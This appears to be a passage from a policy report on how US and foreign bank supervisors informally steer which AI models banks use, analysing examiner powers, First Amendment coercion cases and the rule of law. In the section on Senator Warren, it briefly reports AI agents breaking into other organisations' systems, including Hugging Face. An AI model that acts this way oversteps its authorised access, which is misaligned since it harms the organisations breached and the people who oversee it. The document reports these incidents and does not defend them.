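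Examiners can also make a supervisory observation about a model. They are not allowed to demand a plan, track what the bank does, or turn the observation into an MRA merely because the bank ignored it. But they can use the facts behind it to justify the bank's rating, and this may be the most important power they still have to informally influence which models banks use. For example, an examiner who thinks a bank knows too little about its AI supplier could say so in an observation and also give the bank a worse management score.

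The ban on using reputation risk bears more directly on the choice of supplier. The OCC and the FDIC limit the term to reasons "not clearly and directly related" to a bank's financial or operational condition. Their proposal barred them from encouraging a bank to end a contract with another company because of reputation risk, and they adopted it with minor changes (FDIC, 2026). An examiner therefore should not advise a bank to drop an AI company because the company is unpopular in Washington. The ban does not cover doubts about whether the company's model is secure, because a security failure can disrupt the bank's operations.

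The agencies argued that supervisors are bad at predicting public opinion and that vague worries about reputation let supervisors act on their personal views. The agencies also found that matters requiring attention (MRAs) that mentioned reputation risk did not predict which banks would fail. That is a good reason to stop using reputation as a separate category, although MRAs have purposes other than preventing failures.

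### Do the limits stop examiners from dealing with AI?

On October 23, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, asked all three agencies to withdraw their new limits on supervisory criticism, according to FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats* (2026). She argued that it is hard to judge whether the probability of a cyberattack is "abnormal", particularly while AI is changing the threat so quickly, so examiners might have to leave a weakness alone until it was too late. She cited recent cases in which AI models had broken into other organisations' systems, including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

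Warren had made a related complaint in a June letter to Treasury Secretary Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She warned that models such as Mythos could help attackers while cuts to bank examiner staffing were leaving the financial system more exposed. If she is right about staffing, changing the legal standard would solve only part of the problem.

The agencies argue that examiners have limited time and should spend it on problems that could seriously damage a bank. To address cybersecurity, the August rule gives the example of a bank that runs outdated operating systems and is slow to install security fixes. An examiner might be able to act in that case because attackers often exploit such weaknesses and other controls may not make up for them. Campbell reported in September that Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve wants bank boards and managers to work actively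 against AI-enabled attacks, but thinks supervisors should adjust their oversight to a bank's size and complexity.

The two sides disagree most about dangers that are unlikely but severe. Suppose a flaw in an AI agent gives a bank a 5% chance each year of a breach that would wipe out a tenth of its capital. Few people would call that breach likely, so the OCC would struggle to treat the flaw as an unsafe practice. It might still be able to issue an MRA, which requires only that harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. The agencies wrote that foreseeable conditions can include outcomes other than the most probable one. They argued that examiners could have used this standard in 2022 to warn Silicon Valley Bank about rising interest rates, months before it collapsed.

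Warren's complaint about the word "likely" is therefore stronger against the limits on enforcement than against the limits on MRAs. But the Silicon Valley Bank example is a little too convenient, because examiners had decades of experience with interest rates and have almost none with AI agents. A bank could dismiss an early warning about an agent as speculation. The OCC acknowledged that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks, although it thought this unlikely. It expected banks to save more than $100 million, mostly because they would have fewer MRAs to address.

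Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Warren is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee, according to PYMNTS's *Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks* (2026). As chair, she could hold hearings on the limits. The new Congress might also get another chance to cancel the August rule under the Congressional Review Act, which restarts the review period for rules that arrive late in a session. But President Trump could veto the cancellation, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

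### Could a supervisor publish a list of discouraged AI models?

No US bank supervisor has published such a list. A supervisor could legally issue some versions without public comment, depending on what it wrote and how examiners used the list.

| What the supervisor publishes | Likely legal status |
|---|---|
| Results of security tests on ten models, without advice | Information, which needs no public comment |
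| The same results, with advice to be careful with three of the models | A policy statement, if examiners will accept any of the ten from a bank with good controls |
| A list of models whose use examiners must treat as imprudent | A binding rule, unlawful without public comment |
| A list of approved models, with a promise not to criticise banks that use them | Probably final action, and possibly a binding rule |
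| A standard for choosing models, issued as a Section 39 guideline | Enforceable through a plan and then an order |

The approved list could be easier to challenge than the discouraged one, though it may look friendlier. It would promise protection to banks that choose certain models, which resembles the protection that made official advice reviewable in *Bennett v. Spear*. It would also make every other model look risky by comparison.

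A disclaimer would help the supervisor, but a court could still conclude, as in *Appalachian Power*, that the list was binding in practice if every bank that used a listed model got the same finding, or if banks had to apply for permission to keep using one. The supervisor would be safer if it published its evidence, explained how a bank could use a listed model responsibly, and could point to banks that had done so without trouble.

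The August rule would also limit what the OCC and the FDIC could do with a list, because an MRA would still need objective facts about how the particular bank used the model and how that use could seriously damage its finances. A Chinese open-weight model that summarises public documents on an isolated computer would probably never meet that test, but the same model in a payment system might. Either agency would have to amend its own regulation before it could criticise a bank based on the list alone.

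The reasons for listing a model matter too. The OCC and the FDIC could cite evidence that a model writes insecure code, but not their own or the public's dislike of its developer's politics. A worry that America depends too heavily on Chinese technology is harder to classify, because that dependence may be a legitimate national concern without endangering any particular bank.

If a supervisor wanted to ban a model outright, it could propose a regulation and take comments. It would have to publish its evidence, and the developer could respond to it. Banks could explain what replacing the model would cost, and a court could check whether the supervisor had taken these comments seriously.

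A developer would have more reason than a bank to challenge an informal list, because it would lose sales and would not risk offending an examiner. The list would not have to be addressed to the developer, just as the advice challenged by the ranchers in *Bennett v. Spear* was not addressed to them. But the developer would need to show that the list had legal consequences, and it could not see the examination reports that might prove this. If examiners only asked each bank in private why it used the model, the developer might not know there was anything to challenge.

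## When does official persuasion become unlawful coercion?

A US official may tell banks that an AI company is dishonest or dangerous and urge them to stop buying from it. But the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, bars the official from threatening the banks in order to punish the company for its opinions. The company can sue over such a threat even if the agency has issued no rule and made no final decision, so the First Amendment can help where administrative law does not. It does little for a company whose product officials dislike for reasons unrelated to speech.

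### Rhode Island's list of objectionable books

The leading early case is the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to keep indecent books away from young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it sent a distributor lists of books it considered "objectionable" for readers under 18 and asked the distributor to cooperate. The commission pointed out that the local police had the lists too, and that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer later came to check, and the distributor stopped supplying the books.

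Four publishers sued. The state replied that the commission was only advising booksellers, but the Court called the arrangement a "system of informal censorship". The distributor had reasonably taken the notices as threats. The state admitted that several of the listed books were not legally obscene, yet the commission had listed them without giving the publishers a hearing, and the publishers had no way to get a court to review the list. A government body can therefore violate the First Amendment even if it has no power to punish, and even if it threatens someone other than the speaker.

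### A financial regulator and the NRA

In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a regulator of banks and insurers. The case never went to trial, so the courts had to assume that the account given by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, was true.

In October 2017 Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the NRA promoted to its members. The policy violated New York law by covering gun owners for some intentional crimes, and the NRA had no licence to promote it. Lockton administered the NRA's policies, and Chubb and Lloyd's of London underwrote them.

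In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Lockton's chairman soon phoned the NRA to say the company would cut all ties because it feared losing its New York licence. Two days later, Vullo met senior executives of Lloyd's and told them she wanted to weaken the NRA. She also brought up technical violations across the insurance market, many of them unrelated to the NRA. According to the NRA, she offered to overlook these if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed.

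In April Vullo sent guidance letters to insurers and banks, encouraging them to review their relationships with the NRA and manage their "reputational risks". A press release the same day urged them to join the companies that had already cut ties. All three insurance companies later admitted breaking the law, paid fines of between $1.3 million and $7 million, and agreed not to offer any more NRA-endorsed insurance, even if it was lawful.

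All nine justices agreed that the NRA had a valid claim. A plaintiff has to describe conduct that the recipient could reasonably have taken as an official threat, and the aim of the threat must have been to silence the plaintiff or punish it for speaking. Lower courts usually weigh four factors:

- the official's wording and tone
- the official's power over the recipient
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat
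- whether the official mentioned bad consequences

None of these factors is decisive. Vullo had great power over Lloyd's, and Lloyd's did what she wanted. Minutes of a later board meeting show that Lloyd's had come to see guns as a regulatory matter. The Court also held that a promise can be as coercive as a threat, so Vullo's offer of leniency made no difference.

Vullo argued that the insurers had broken the law, and that she had regulated insurance rather than speech. The Court answered that a regulator may enforce insurance law, but not to silence a client of the insurers. It cited an earlier case about a sheriff who had pressed credit card companies to stop serving a website he disliked, a method the judges in that case compared to killing someone by cutting off their oxygen.

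It is less clear how much pressure is too much. Before *Vullo*, some lower courts required a threat strong enough to overwhelm the recipient. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, argues that *Vullo* bars any deliberate threat or promise made to suppress speech, however small and even if it fails. ("Jawboning" is the usual American word for informal official pressure.) That fits the Court's reasoning, but Lakier acknowledges that the Court did not expressly reject those lower-court decisions, so some judges may continue to follow them. *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper* proposes looking at the threat, the official's authority to make it and their power to carry it out. Bank supervisors would usually have considerable power to carry out a threat.

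### The NRA wins the argument and loses the case

After the Supreme Court sent the case back, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, gave Vullo qualified immunity in *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025). Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. In the earlier cases, officials had targeted speakers or businesses that spread their speech, such as a book distributor or a billboard company, whereas Vullo had pressed insurers about insurance. The judges added that they had wrongly ruled in her favour in 2022, so they could not reasonably expect her to have known in 2018 whether her conduct was legal.

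On February 23, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case again (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). That effectively ended the lawsuit after almost eight years (Washington Examiner, *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case*).

A state regulator who copied Vullo today would find it much harder to claim ignorance of the law. Federal examiners are better protected from damages suits, because Congress lets people sue state officials for damages when they violate the Constitution but has passed no equivalent law for federal officials. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against federal officers for retaliating against speech. An AI developer in a dispute with the OCC would therefore normally have to ask for an injunction, a court order against future pressure.

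### Proving that pressure caused the decision

To get an injunction, the developer would have to show that officials are likely to cause it harm that an injunction could prevent. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users, failed to show this. They had accused dozens of federal officials and agencies of pressing companies such as Facebook and Twitter to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court voted six to three to cancel the injunction they had won, holding that they lacked standing, the right to bring a case. It did not decide whether anyone had been coerced.

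The companies had their own reasons for removing posts and had started before the officials contacted them. For each plaintiff, the Court wanted evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular company about a topic before that company restricted the plaintiff's posts on it. Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest to providing it, but Facebook had begun limiting her pages in October 2020, before the White House had contacted it about Covid-19. By the time she sued in 2022, the pressure had mostly stopped, and Facebook could keep its policies whatever a court ordered the government to do.

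A bank may drop an AI model for reasons other than official pressure, such as price or security. If an examiner criticised the model in May and the bank dropped it in June, the timing would support the developer's claim of coercion. But if the bank's records showed that it had been looking for a replacement since March, the developer would probably lose.

The developer might also never hear about the examiner's remark, because a bank generally may not tell its suppliers what an examiner said. The NRA, by contrast, got a call from Lockton's chairman and could read the letters Vullo published.

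Plaintiffs can still win when officials take credit for a company's decision. In *Rosado v. Bondi*, the creators of a Facebook group and an app, Eyes Up, sued after Facebook and Apple removed them. Both dealt with the public activities of immigration officers. Attorney General Pam Bondi had boasted that "we had Apple and Google take down the ICEBlock apps", and Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement. The judge found that the plaintiffs had standing despite *Murthy* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He granted a preliminary injunction on April 17, 2026 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Rosado v. Bondi*), after concluding that Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had probably violated the First Amendment (Calvert, 2026, *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy*).

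The *Murthy* plaintiffs also won some protection when the Justice Department (2026) settled their case in March 2026. Under the settlement, the Surgeon General's office and two federal agencies may not threaten social media companies to make them suppress the plaintiffs' posts, but they can still call a post wrong. Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* reported that the settlement covers only the plaintiffs' own accounts and lasts ten years, although the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* describes the ban as permanent. Because it covers only the plaintiffs, the settlement would not protect an AI developer.

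### When is pressure against an AI model about speech?

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately in *Vullo* to stress that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment. Governments coerce people whenever they enforce a law. Lakier recounts that in the early 1960s, critics accused President Kennedy of threatening steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to stop them from raising prices. This was heavy pressure, but it was about prices rather than speech. Pressure on banks to avoid an insecure AI model would similarly be about security.

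Speech is clearly involved when officials punish a developer for its opinions, as a federal court found they had done to Anthropic. Jackson thought courts should treat such cases as retaliation and ask whether the official would have done the same thing if the developer had kept quiet.

The law is less settled when officials object to a model's answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show. A developer could argue that it does something similar when it trains a model to answer a certain way. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case.

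Chinese developers face an additional problem because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans do have a right to receive foreign ideas, which the Court relied on in 1965 to protect people who wanted communist publications from overseas. A bank might invoke that right, but the argument would seem strained if it used the model only to check payslips.

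Whether pressure is unlawful may depend on the official's reason for it. An examiner who objects to a model because it gives customers the wrong loan fees is doing ordinary consumer protection, but one who objects because it criticises the president is targeting a viewpoint. Some Chinese models tend to write less secure code when a request is politically sensitive. An objection to that is harder to classify, though an examiner could reasonably worry about the code without caring about the politics.

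### When official criticism costs a firm its customers

A developer may also have a due process claim, which does not depend on speech. The Constitution requires the government to follow fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty or property, but damage to reputation alone does not count as such a loss. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had given shopkeepers a leaflet naming Edward Davis as an active shoplifter, although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court rejected his claim because the police had harmed his reputation without taking away any legal right.

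Courts apply a "stigma-plus" test, which requires the plaintiff to show a damaging official statement, normally a false one, and the loss of a legal right or status. A company that officials bar from government contracts may pass, but losing customers is usually not enough, because the customers made their own choice. The federal appeals court in Washington took this view in *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), which concerned the damage that environmental orders did to a company's share price and credit.

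Some courts also accept that officials deprive a firm of liberty when they effectively shut it out of its line of business. Payday lenders tried this argument after Operation Choke Point, claiming that bank regulators had branded them as risky and caused them to lose their bank accounts. In 2015 a judge let the claim proceed, but in 2017 she refused an injunction because their evidence was too weak. They settled with the FDIC in 2019. An AI developer that lost a few banks as customers but kept thousands of others would have a harder case.

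A developer that wins its case might still not get its customers back. The usual remedy is notice of the accusation and a chance to answer it, and officials could then repeat the criticism. The chance to answer could still be valuable to a developer whose model had failed a badly designed security test.

### Three hypothetical cases

In each of these cases, a bank stops using an AI model after an official speaks.

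| | An examiner asks whether the bank uses a Chinese model | An examiner says a merger would be easier to approve without the model | An official urges banks to drop a developer who criticised the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over the bank | Strong | Very strong, because the bank needs approval | Depends on the official |
| Wording | A question | An offer | A request |
| Consequences mentioned | None | Easier approval | Depends on what else the official says |
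| Aimed at speech? | Probably not | Not on these facts | Yes, if the criticism is the reason |
| First Amendment violation? | Very unlikely | Only if the real objection is to speech | Likely if the official conveys a threat |

Examiners have to ask questions to do their job, and this one has an obvious security purpose. It may make the bank nervous, but that does not turn a neutral question into a threat. The case would look different if the examiner came back every month to ask whether the model was gone, like the police officer in Rhode Island, and also complained about the model's answers on Taiwan. If the bank had only answered the question, it would have little to sue over. If the bank dropped the model, the Chinese developer would lose a user, but it probably has no First Amendment rights. An American company that had adapted the model and sold it to the bank would be a better plaintiff,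 though it would still have to prove that the question caused its loss.

The merger example is more coercive because the examiner offers the bank something valuable in return for dropping the model. But if the examiner is worried about security, the First Amendment does not apply, and the bank would have to rely on banking and administrative law. Regulators who review a merger must consider the banks' finances and management, among other things, and poor control of an AI system could be a management problem. If the bank had good controls and the agency refused the merger only because it disliked Chinese technology, the bank could challenge the refusal as arbitrary.

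The bank would have standing if the agency refused the merger. If the bank drops the model and gets approval, it has no refusal to challenge and little reason to complain. The developer has a reason to sue but may never learn about the agency's conversation with the bank. The most useful evidence would be a written explanation from the agency and records showing whether the agency had approved mergers by other banks that used the same model.

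The critic's case is closest to *Vullo*. A senator who makes the appeal in a speech is probably trying to persuade, and banks can ignore it. If the head of the OCC makes it in a private meeting with banks that are waiting for examination results, the banks could reasonably hear a threat even if nobody mentions a penalty. An OCC or FDIC examiner who justified the appeal by citing the developer's unpopularity would also break the agencies' rule on reputation risk.

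The official might defend the advice by showing that the developer's model had a serious security flaw. A critical test report from before the developer spoke out would support that defense, but a report ordered the morning after would look like an excuse.

The developer would be the natural plaintiff because the official was punishing its speech. It would need to identify at least one bank that left because of the pressure, and show that the pressure was continuing or likely to return. It should also ask the court to order the government to notify the banks of any injunction. Without notice, a bank might keep avoiding the developer because it still believed its supervisor wanted it to. The judge in *Rosado* ordered written notice to Apple and Meta.

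## How do supervisors outside the United States steer banks' use of AI?

Supervisors in Britain, the European Union and Singapore steer banks' use of AI mainly through published texts, which cover controls in detail but rarely address whose model to buy. Chinese officials have been more willing to tell firms which products to avoid, usually in private.

### United Kingdom

The main British text is *SS1/23*, issued in May 2023 by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect a year later. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the damage from a model's weaknesses. The PRA's definition of a model is broad enough to include one that produces words instead of numbers, so the principles can cover the large language models that US agencies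 left out of their own guidance in April 2026.

The PRA first proposed to apply the principles to all the banks it regulates, but then limited them to firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, according to its *PS6/23* (2023). Some readers took this to mean that the principles covered only those capital models. UK Finance's blog post *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) SS1/23* reports that technical officers at the Bank of England, when asked, confirmed that the principles apply to all models. So even when a supervisor publishes its expectations, a bank may need to ask privately what they cover.

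A bank in scope assesses itself against the principles, plans how to close any gaps and makes a senior manager responsible for the work. The PRA cannot fine a bank merely for departing from a principle. But a separate, binding PRA rule requires banks to have effective risk management systems, and the PRA could treat a neglected principle as a sign that a bank's systems are poor. It can also order a review by an outside expert at the bank's expense.

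English courts are fairly willing to review regulators' policies before anyone has been punished under them. In 2011 the High Court heard the British Bankers' Association's challenge to a regulator's policy on complaints about payment protection insurance, which banks had sold to many people who could not use it. The judge considered the banks' arguments about the policy itself before ruling against them.

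The principles affect the choice of supplier indirectly. A bank that buys a model should make sure the supplier has validated it to the same standard the bank applies to its own models. This puts developers that keep their tests secret at a disadvantage, wherever they are based.

The Bank of England's public statements about advanced AI in 2026 often concerned the financial system as a whole. In April, Reuters reported that the Bank had rejected MPs' accusation that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and had pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations (*Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). Its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for dangers to the whole system, was examining the operational risks from AI suppliers, among other subjects (CMS's *BoE*). In June, Breeden called on central banks to adapt quickly to AI agents and cooperate internationally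 (*Agents of change*, 2026).

The PRA gave some of the largest firms more specific views in person. It met their chief risk officers twice in October 2025 to discuss how SS1/23 applies to AI, according to RegAlert, a regulatory news site.

British authorities also have direct powers over suppliers, because many banks depend on the same few companies. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Regulators can then set binding requirements for that supplier and, if it breaks them, stop it serving financial firms. This is the closest thing in British banking law to a power to ban an AI company. In January 2026 a committee of MPs complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

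### European Union

The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes guidelines for the EU's banks and their national supervisors. In its 2020 lending guidelines, it advised banks to make sure they understand the automated models they use to assess borrowers.

Under the law that created the EBA, supervisors and banks must "make every effort to comply" with its guidelines. Each national supervisor has two months to tell the EBA whether it complies or intends to. A supervisor that does neither must give its reasons, and the EBA publishes the fact that it refused. Supervisors do most of the explaining under this "comply or explain" system, because a bank has to report on its own compliance only if the particular guidelines require it. A bank's main reason to follow the guidelines is that its supervisor has publicly promised to apply them.

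The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has made it hard to challenge such texts directly. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), Belgium asked the EU courts to annul a European Commission recommendation on online gambling. The Court of Justice held that they could not hear the case, because the EU treaties exclude recommendations from this kind of action. It allowed an exception for a text labelled a recommendation if its content shows that the issuing body meant it to be binding. The exception did not help Belgium, because the Commission had mostly used optional wording.

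In *FBF v ACPR* (2021), the French banking federation challenged an announcement by the French supervisor, the ACPR, that it would comply with EBA guidelines on how banks should design and sell products for consumers. The federation argued in a French court that the EBA had exceeded its powers, and the court referred the question to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice held that nobody could bring a direct action to annul the guidelines, because they were not binding, but that a national court could ask it whether they were valid. It then examined the EBA's powers in some detail and upheld the guidelines.

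If the EBA advised supervisors to discourage AI models without published safety tests, a small French bank could challenge the ACPR's decision to follow that advice. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro zone's most significant banks, which would find a similar challenge harder because national courts cannot annul the ECB's acts. A large bank would probably have to wait for an ECB decision addressed to it and challenge that decision in the EU courts.

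An AI developer might find it easier to challenge a regulator's warning in court in France than in the United States. In 2016 France's highest administrative court agreed to review a financial regulator's public warnings about investments sold by a company called Fairvesta. It reasoned that courts should be able to review a regulator's statement if it could have significant economic effects or aimed to change people's behaviour considerably. Fairvesta eventually lost, but a developer whose bank customers left after an official warning could use the same reasoning. In the United States, the developer would first have to show final agency action.

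The EU also has a binding law on banks' technology, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Banks must keep a register of their technology suppliers, plan how to leave the important ones and put certain terms in their contracts. EU authorities designate some suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, contained 19 companies, including Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

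The overseers send recommendations to critical suppliers, which may reject them if they explain why. As a last resort, supervisors can then order banks to suspend or stop using the service. DORA also forbids banks to use a critical supplier from outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated critical. These powers, like American supervisors' powers over banks' suppliers, are of little use against an open-weight model that a bank has downloaded.

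### The ECB's letter and the pressure over recovery plans

The ECB had already included banks' AI strategies, governance and risk management in its supervisory priorities for 2026 to 2028. In summer 2026, Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, wrote to major banks about attackers who use AI. She gave the banks until October 31 to submit an action plan to their day-to-day supervisors (Computer Weekly's *European Central Bank demands AI security ’action plan’*). She warned that AI can quickly find old, unfixed weaknesses.

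Francesco Canepa reported that Buch told banks to start with systems exposed to the internet, including third-party software and open-source components, and to fix security holes faster. The ECB postponed a separate survey on technology to make time for this work. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* adds that the letter cites DORA, and that banks should get assurances from their technology suppliers about the suppliers' own preparedness. A bank might eventually replace a supplier that refuses to give any. But the letter was about defending banks against AI, and a bank could do everything Buch wanted without changing its own AI model.

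According to Canepa, the Bank of England was not issuing "edicts", and the Federal Reserve favoured a lighter approach. By October the British and European supervisors may have been closer in practice. Anand and colleagues reported that both the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Three people with knowledge of the supervisors' thinking said officials were concerned that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had previously feared. A senior executive at a large European bank told Reuters of similar worries about major damage within six months.

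Pressure over recovery plans only weakly affects which model a bank chooses, because these plans are mainly for getting systems running again after an attack. But it could lead a bank that relies on one AI company to arrange for a second, as could US examiners' questions about exit strategies.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued final guidelines on AI risk on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, including generative AI and AI agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). MAS plans to ask firms in 2027 what further guidance on agents they would find useful.

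The Monetary Authority of Singapore expects firms to make clear who is accountable for AI, manage its risks from development to retirement, and control the risks of AI they get from other companies (Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026)). Firms can adapt these measures to the risk of their AI use. The guidelines are not yet in effect. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on October 7, 2027, and the parts on life-cycle controls and staff capability take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

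The industry had plenty of chances to influence MAS's guidelines. MAS consulted on a draft from November 2025 to January 2026, and ASIFMA (2026), a lobby for financial firms in Asia, strongly supported the draft's aims. In March MAS published a handbook it had developed with a group of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, the law firm Linklaters judged the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act, but still detailed enough that many firms would probably have to make major changes.

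A firm that departs from guidelines issued by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) commits no offence and owes no civil penalty, as Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains. (MAS also issues binding "notices".) But MAS can take the departure into account when it assesses how risky the firm is, and can require it to do more. US regulators have promised not to criticise banks for ignoring their guidance on quantitative models. MAS has made no such promise, so its guidelines may carry more weight even though neither is binding.

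Singapore's courts can review MAS's decisions, but they would probably require a decision to have some legal effect before striking it down. A bank might therefore have to wait until MAS ordered it to take extra measures before it could challenge MAS's guidelines in court. No well-known case has tested this for guidelines.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) holds firms responsible for AI in the services they provide, even if another company developed or operates it (CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026)). MAS does not tell firms which AI companies to use, but this approach may favour established companies that can document their models, as may the proposed US guidance on third-party risk.

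### China

Chinese officials often use "window guidance", in which they privately tell a firm what they want it to do. The term comes from Japan, where the central bank used to tell commercial banks how much to lend. Chinese officials may phone a company, call in its managers or send an unpublished notice. Outsiders usually learn about the guidance from unnamed sources.

The best-known AI cases are about chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that regulators were using window guidance to discourage Chinese companies from buying the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. According to press reports, officials privately urged companies in August to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported in September that the internet regulator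 had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

The buyers in these cases were technology companies. In March 2026, however, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office computers. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can run on many models, so the warning restricted a way of using AI without favouring any developer's model.

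Window guidance has no formal legal force. But a company that ignores it may later need a licence or a contract from the same officials, and the state is the main shareholder of China's largest banks. Courts are also unlikely to help a bank, because in 2018 the Supreme People's Court listed "administrative guidance" among the official acts that people cannot challenge in an administrative lawsuit.

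China also has binding rules on AI, and their effects are easy to confuse with those of window guidance. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to register it with the internet regulator, and the models on the regulator's published lists appear to be Chinese. A bank that wants a chatbot for its customers therefore has a legal reason to choose a Chinese model, even if no official has mentioned the subject. The rules do not apply to tools that only the bank's staff use, so private pressure would be easier to detect in the bank's choice of those tools.

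### Do published expectations have clearer effects?

| | United Kingdom | European Union | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Published principles | Published guidelines, plus DORA | Published guidelines | Mostly private instructions |
| Binding? | No, though a general rule stands behind them | Guidelines no, DORA yes | No | Not formally |
| What a bank faces if it departs | A plan to close the gaps, perhaps an expert review | Its supervisor's objections; under DORA, orders and penalties | A worse risk assessment, extra measures | Officials' displeasure, with no stated penalty |
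| Can a court review it? | Yes, fairly readily | Guidelines indirectly, binding decisions directly | Untested for guidelines | No |
| Effect on choice of supplier | Indirect, except for critical third parties | Indirect, except for critical suppliers | Indirect | Officials sometimes name a product |

The largest visible effect of official pressure is in China, which has the most secretive system. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the three months to late April 2025, when the US government began to require export licences for them. The US later granted some licences, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the chips in the three months to late October. The company said large orders had not arrived because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. Officials in Beijing probably caused only part of the drop, since Chinese buyers may also have feared that the US would change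 its policy again.

The instructions probably worked because officials named a product and spoke to companies that had good reason to fear them, not because the instructions were secret. The effect is visible only because Nvidia, a listed company, publishes its sales. Banks do not publish which AI models they use, so British or European supervisors could have greatly influenced those choices without anyone outside noticing.

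Whether guidance is specific probably matters more than whether it is public. US banks responded both to the FDIC's private letters about crypto-assets and to the public clarification of the leveraged lending guidance, and in each case they knew which activity supervisors disliked. SS1/23 and the MAS guidelines are public but general, so they will probably change banks' records and controls a good deal but have little effect on which models banks choose, unless supervisors become more specific in meetings.

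Published guidance has a known start date and scope, which makes its effect easier to measure. Researchers could compare British banks inside and outside the scope of SS1/23, before and after May 2024. The banks in scope are mostly larger, so researchers would have to check that both groups were adopting AI models in a similar way before that date. In Singapore, they could start collecting data now, a year before the first guidelines take effect, though firms that prepare early would make the comparison less clear. No published study has done either, or compared how banks in the four systems choose their models.

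The ECB may now have some of the missing information. Its supervisors should have received action plans from the euro zone's major banks by the end of October, and some of those plans may list the outside software each bank relies on. According to Canepa, the ECB intends to share its findings to help banks see where they need to improve. If it also published how many banks had changed a supplier since its letter, outsiders could begin to judge whether this kind of pressure affects what banks buy.

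## What does steering without rules cost the rule of law?

Informal steering can be legal and still leave a bank following expectations that officials have never published and could change at any time. This is hard to reconcile with the rule of law, the principle that a government should act through known rules that bind its own officials too. Defenders of informal steering reply that rules alone cannot keep up with banks or AI, and that a supervisor who waits for a rule may act too late.

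### Fuller's standards

The best-known list of what makes rules work as law comes from *The Morality of Law* (1964), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Fuller invented a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways, such as keeping his code secret and changing it too often for anyone to follow. The table applies five of Fuller's eight standards to invented cases of a bank choosing an AI model.

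| Laws should be | How informal steering could fall short |
|---|---|
| Public | An examiner tells one bank that its AI supplier worries him, and the bank may not tell anyone else |
| Clear | Officials say in an unrecorded meeting that banks should "be careful" with a model, and each bank remembers it differently |
| Stable | An agency withdraws its guidance after an election, when a bank has just spent a year following it |
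| Possible to follow | An examiner wants a small bank to explain exactly how a language model reached an answer, which even the developer cannot do |
| Applied as announced | An agency promises that a checklist is optional, but examiners give lower ratings to banks that ignore it |

Fuller was writing about laws, and guidance is not law, but Parrillo's interviews suggest that some firms have little practical choice about following it. Those firms need to know what guidance means as much as they would with a law. Fuller did not expect any government to meet all his standards perfectly, and the standards can conflict. For example, an agency that keeps correcting an unclear text makes it clearer but less stable.

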